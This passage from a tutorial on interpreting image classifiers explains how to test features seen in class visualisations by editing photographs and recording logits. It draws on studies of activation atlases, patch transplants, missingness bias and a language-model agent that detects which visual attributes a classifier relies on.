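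You can test the stripes by pasting them onto photographs of great white sharks and painting them out of photographs of tiger sharks, recording all the logits before and after each edit. You can then repeat the edits with a control patch of the same size in the same place, such as plain grey skin. The effect of the stripes is the change in S_c − S_r with the stripes, minus the change with the control.

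Suppose pasting stripes onto a great white raises the tiger shark's logit by 1.5 relative to the great white's, and pasting a plain patch raises it by 0.4 because the patch covers some of the great white's markings. The stripes then account for the remaining 1.1.

Removing a feature leaves a gap, and whatever fills it can itself be evidence for a class, as the mask was in the photograph of the garden spider. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out small squares of ImageNet photographs and found that a ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, including "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Once they had covered a quarter of the photograph, most of the new predictions were largely unrelated to the original ones. A vision transformer, which can skip the missing squares, kept predicting classes related to the original.

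For other networks, it is safer to try several fillings, such as the average colour, a blur and a generated background, and check that the results agree. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) reports that generated fillings removed discriminative features more effectively than the usual alternatives.

### Step 5: say what kind of feature it is

The two sets of measurements can agree or disagree:

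| Advantage in the class image | Effect in photographs | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Clear over close rivals | Clear over close rivals | The feature is discriminative, and the classifier relies on it |
| Clear only over unrelated classes | Clear only over unrelated classes | The close rivals share the feature, and the classifier uses it to rule out other classes |
| Clear over close rivals | None | The synthetic image exaggerates the feature, or photographs contain other evidence that makes it redundant |
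| None | Clear over close rivals | The synthetic image shows the feature badly, or without something it needs to be combined with |
| None over any class | None over any class | The region is filler, perhaps from the prior |

An outline of the labelled object shows whether the feature is on the object or in the background.

The conclusion should name the rival classes and give the size of the effect. An invented example is: "Painting out the stripes in 200 photographs of tiger sharks divided the odds of tiger shark over great white by 3 in the median photograph, compared with 1.1 for the control patch, and changed the top prediction in 40 photographs." The conclusion should also give the spread, since a feature may matter a lot in a few photographs and hardly at all in the rest.

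### Baseballs, sharks and noodles

In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), Carter, Armstrong and colleagues give the best-known example of comparing two classes and then testing the difference in photographs. They ran a million ImageNet photographs through Inception-V1 and took the activations at one random position in each. They arranged these on a map so that similar activations were close together, divided the map into a grid, and synthesised an image for the average activation in each cell. They called the result an activation atlas. To estimate how much a cell supports a class, they multiplied its activations by the gradient of the class's logit.

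The atlas contains examples of shared context. In a middle layer, the cells showing water support many aquatic animals, although they show no animals. That layer hardly separates lakes from oceans, so support for "lakeside" and "hippopotamus" is mixed with support for "starfish" and "stingray". Another group of cells shows windows, which strongly support "fireboat" but support "streetcar" even more. Windows would therefore raise the "fireboat" logit but have a negative advantage for "fireboat" over "streetcar".

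To compare two classes, Carter and colleagues arranged the cells by the difference in their support for each class. They then pasted a picture resembling one of the most one-sided cells into a photograph of the other class. They describe three pairs:

- **Snorkel and scuba diver.** One cell on the scuba diver's side showed something round, shiny and metallic, which also strongly supported "steam locomotive". The researchers concluded that the network was probably using its locomotive detectors to recognise air tanks.
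- **Grey whale and great white shark.** One cell on the shark's side looked like a baseball. The same detector seemed to respond to red stitching and to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. A small baseball pasted into a photograph of a grey whale changed the prediction to "great white shark", and a larger one changed it to "baseball".
- **Frying pan and wok.** Something like noodles appeared on the wok's side. Pasting noodles into a photograph of a frying pan lowered the original class's score less than the patches in the other examples did. The noodle cells had also shown a smaller difference in support. The researchers suspect that more of the training photographs of woks contained noodles.

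It matters to record every logit because a pasted object can favour a class outside the pair being compared. The baseball supports "great white shark" over "grey whale", but it supports "baseball" more than either, and a large enough ball makes "baseball" the top class. The pasted object also need not be what the network learned about the class. Sharks don't appear with baseballs in the training photographs, so the baseball probably just resembles a feature of the shark. The noodles, by contrast, seem to be real context for woks.

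Carter and colleagues also tested ten patches for each comparison on 1,000 training photographs of the original class. The patches changed the prediction to the intended class in about two in five photographs, and in about half when the researchers chose the best of the four corners and the most effective size for each photograph. They compared the patches with random noise to check that the patches weren't only covering evidence for the original class.

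These are strong results for patches that people designed by looking at synthetic images. But the higher figure comes from the best of several attempts, so a fair comparison would allow a control patch the same number of attempts. The researchers also note that they tested only one network and that not every pair of classes produces a working patch.

#### A failed transplant is weak evidence

Casper and colleagues automated the search for such patches in the 2022 study that ranked rivals by confusion. Their program synthesises patches that push one class towards another, finds natural images that produce similar activations, and tests the closest matches in photographs. It found working patches for all nine cases they knew of from earlier research, including the three above.

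They then paired each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes with its five closest rivals and chose ten natural patches for each pair. They defined a patch's success rate as the share of photographs classified as the rival when the patch was added, minus the share without it. Only 6.9% of the 50,000 patches reached a success rate of at least 50%. Of the control patches, which they cut from the centre of photographs of the rival class, only 10.4% did.

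In the control, even a piece of the rival class itself usually failed to change most of the predictions, so a failed transplant does not show that a feature is unimportant. A prediction changes only if the patch outweighs everything else in the photograph. If the great white's logit leads by 2.0 and pasting in stripes narrows that lead by 1.2, the prediction stays the same, though the odds have moved by a factor of 3.3. Recording the logits would detect this shift, which counting changed predictions would miss.

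The problem is worse when the classes are very different. When the researchers tried to get photographs of clothing classified as traffic-related objects, only one of 1,000 natural patches worked on at least half the photographs.

### An agent that revises its hypotheses

Checking every class by hand would take a long time, so Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model, as an agent to do much of the work. The agent proposes attributes the classifier may rely on and writes short programs to test them. It can look up the highest-scoring photographs, generate images from text, edit images, and get the classifier's scores.

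When the agent reaches a conclusion, a separate copy of the language model writes prompts for ten images that should score high and ten that should score low. Both sets contain the object, but only the first has the suspected attribute. If the scores do not separate the two sets well enough, the agent examines the exceptions and starts another round. In one run, it first concluded that a classifier favoured teddy bears in educational settings, but revised this hypothesis when images of children playing with the bears scored highest. The agent can take up to ten rounds but usually stops after two to four.

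#### Flowers in a vase

To test the agent's conclusions, Li and colleagues built 130 classifiers with known dependencies of 18 types, including colour, material, setting, and the age or gender of people in the picture. Each combines an object detector with a second model that checks for the chosen attribute, and the score falls if the attribute is missing. One classifier gives vases lower scores if they don't contain flowers, and the agent correctly identified this dependency. This shows that the agent can recover a dependency that researchers built in, but not that ordinary classifiers need flowers to recognise a vase.

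The agent's descriptions predicted the classifiers' scores better over successive rounds, and did better than three alternatives that did not revise their conclusions. In a separate test, GPT-4 judged which of two descriptions was closer to the true dependency. When the dependency was strong, it chose the agent's in 59% to 62% of comparisons, a modest advantage over the 50% that would mean no preference.

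The agent had more trouble when a classifier depended on two attributes. It found both in four out of five cases where the classifier required both, such as a wooden bench on a beach, but in only one out of five where either was enough. In three of those five, it found neither. When one classifier favoured benches that were either wooden or on a beach, the agent concluded that it favoured traditional park benches in natural settings. The researchers suggest that the agent tends to stop after finding one attribute. This matters for class visualisations too, because any one of several features can be enough to raise a class score.

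The agent also did worse on unusual dependencies, such as a tie detector that responds more when a woman wears the tie. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to the language model's expectations, which can produce confirmation bias. The image generator is also biased and almost always produced images of men when prompted for a person wearing a tie. When the generator's bias matched the classifier's, the agent needed more rounds to find the dependency, presumably because few of the generated images showed women for comparison.

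#### From generated images to photographs

The agent also examined two existing models, CLIP and an object detector called YOLOv8. Li and colleagues checked its conclusions on real photographs with and without each attribute:

| Object and suspected attribute | Generated images, with / without | Photographs, with / without |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, in a classroom (CLIP) | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
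| Scientist, in a laboratory (CLIP) | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
| Biker, from behind or at 45 degrees (YOLOv8) | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.03 |
| Pedestrian, on a crosswalk (YOLOv8) | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |

The differences have the same direction in photographs but not the same size. The difference shrinks from 0.05 to 0.02 for teachers and grows from 0.03 to 0.15 for bikers. The researchers selected these photographs rather than editing them, so the groups may differ in other ways. For example, people on crosswalks may be easier to see.

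The agent measures only the target class's score, so it can detect that a model relies on an attribute but not whether the attribute is specific to that class or shared with others. For example, a classroom might raise CLIP's score for "student" as much as for "teacher". A small change to the agent's programs, to also record the scores of a few competing classes, would show which is the case.

Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, asked a similar agent to explain parts of language models that researchers had already analysed. The agent did not consistently do better when it designed its own experiments than when it made a single pass through a fixed set of results. It also showed signs of having memorised one published analysis, and could guess others from superficial clues. An agent that says a vase classifier relies on flowers could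 likewise be guessing, because vases often hold flowers, so its experiments need checking as well as its answer.

### How the tests can go wrong

**An edit can look unnatural or fail to make the intended change.** Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, measured how often this happens. Their method changes one component of an image's internal representation and uses a generator to draw the result. They applied it to a classifier of fireboats and lifeboats that they had trained to rely on water jets. They counted an edit only if the real classifier changed its decision on the new image and a second measurement confirmed that the intended component had moved in the right direction.

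For the water jet, a simplified copy of the classifier predicted 444 changed decisions. The real classifier changed 109 decisions, and 92 of those passed both checks. For another component, only 4 of 309 predicted changes passed. Without drawing and testing the images, the researchers would have ranked that component second. You can check a hand-made edit the same way, by running the real classifier on it and asking someone who doesn't know the hypothesis to describe what changed.

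**Correlated features can change together.** In photographs of celebrities, some editing methods changed hair colour, make-up and apparent gender at once. Bender and colleagues reduce this problem by changing one component at a time, but a component can still combine several features. In a classifier of freight cars and passenger cars, a component labelled "tracks" actually represented a view straight down a railway line. Editing it often redrew the whole scene and sometimes removed the car, so the rails alone may not have caused the change in the prediction.

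A similar problem affected a well-known experiment that tested whether classifiers rely on shape or texture, using images with the shape of one object and the texture of another. According to *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025), the added texture also carried colours and pieces of outline, and it covered the background as well as the object. Burgert and colleagues instead suppressed one kind of feature at a time. A ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they cut the picture into small squares and shuffled them, which destroys local shape.

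For the shark, the equivalent test is to change the water but keep the animal, its size and the lighting the same. Making several versions, each changing a different one of these, would show which change affects the logits.

**The choice of rivals can change the answer.** Water gives the tiger shark no advantage over the great white but a large one over the hen, so a researcher could support either conclusion by reporting only one comparison. An average over rivals also depends on how they are weighted. Weighting all three equally gives an average advantage of 2.1 for water and 1.2 for the stripes, which makes water look more discriminative. Weighting them by their probabilities for the class image gives 0.2 for water and 1.2 for the stripes, because nearly all the weight goes to the great white.

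With 999 possible rival classes, some will show a large difference by chance, especially in a single image. Naming the rivals in advance prevents a researcher from choosing the most convenient one after seeing the results, and reporting the advantage over each lets readers make the comparison they care about.
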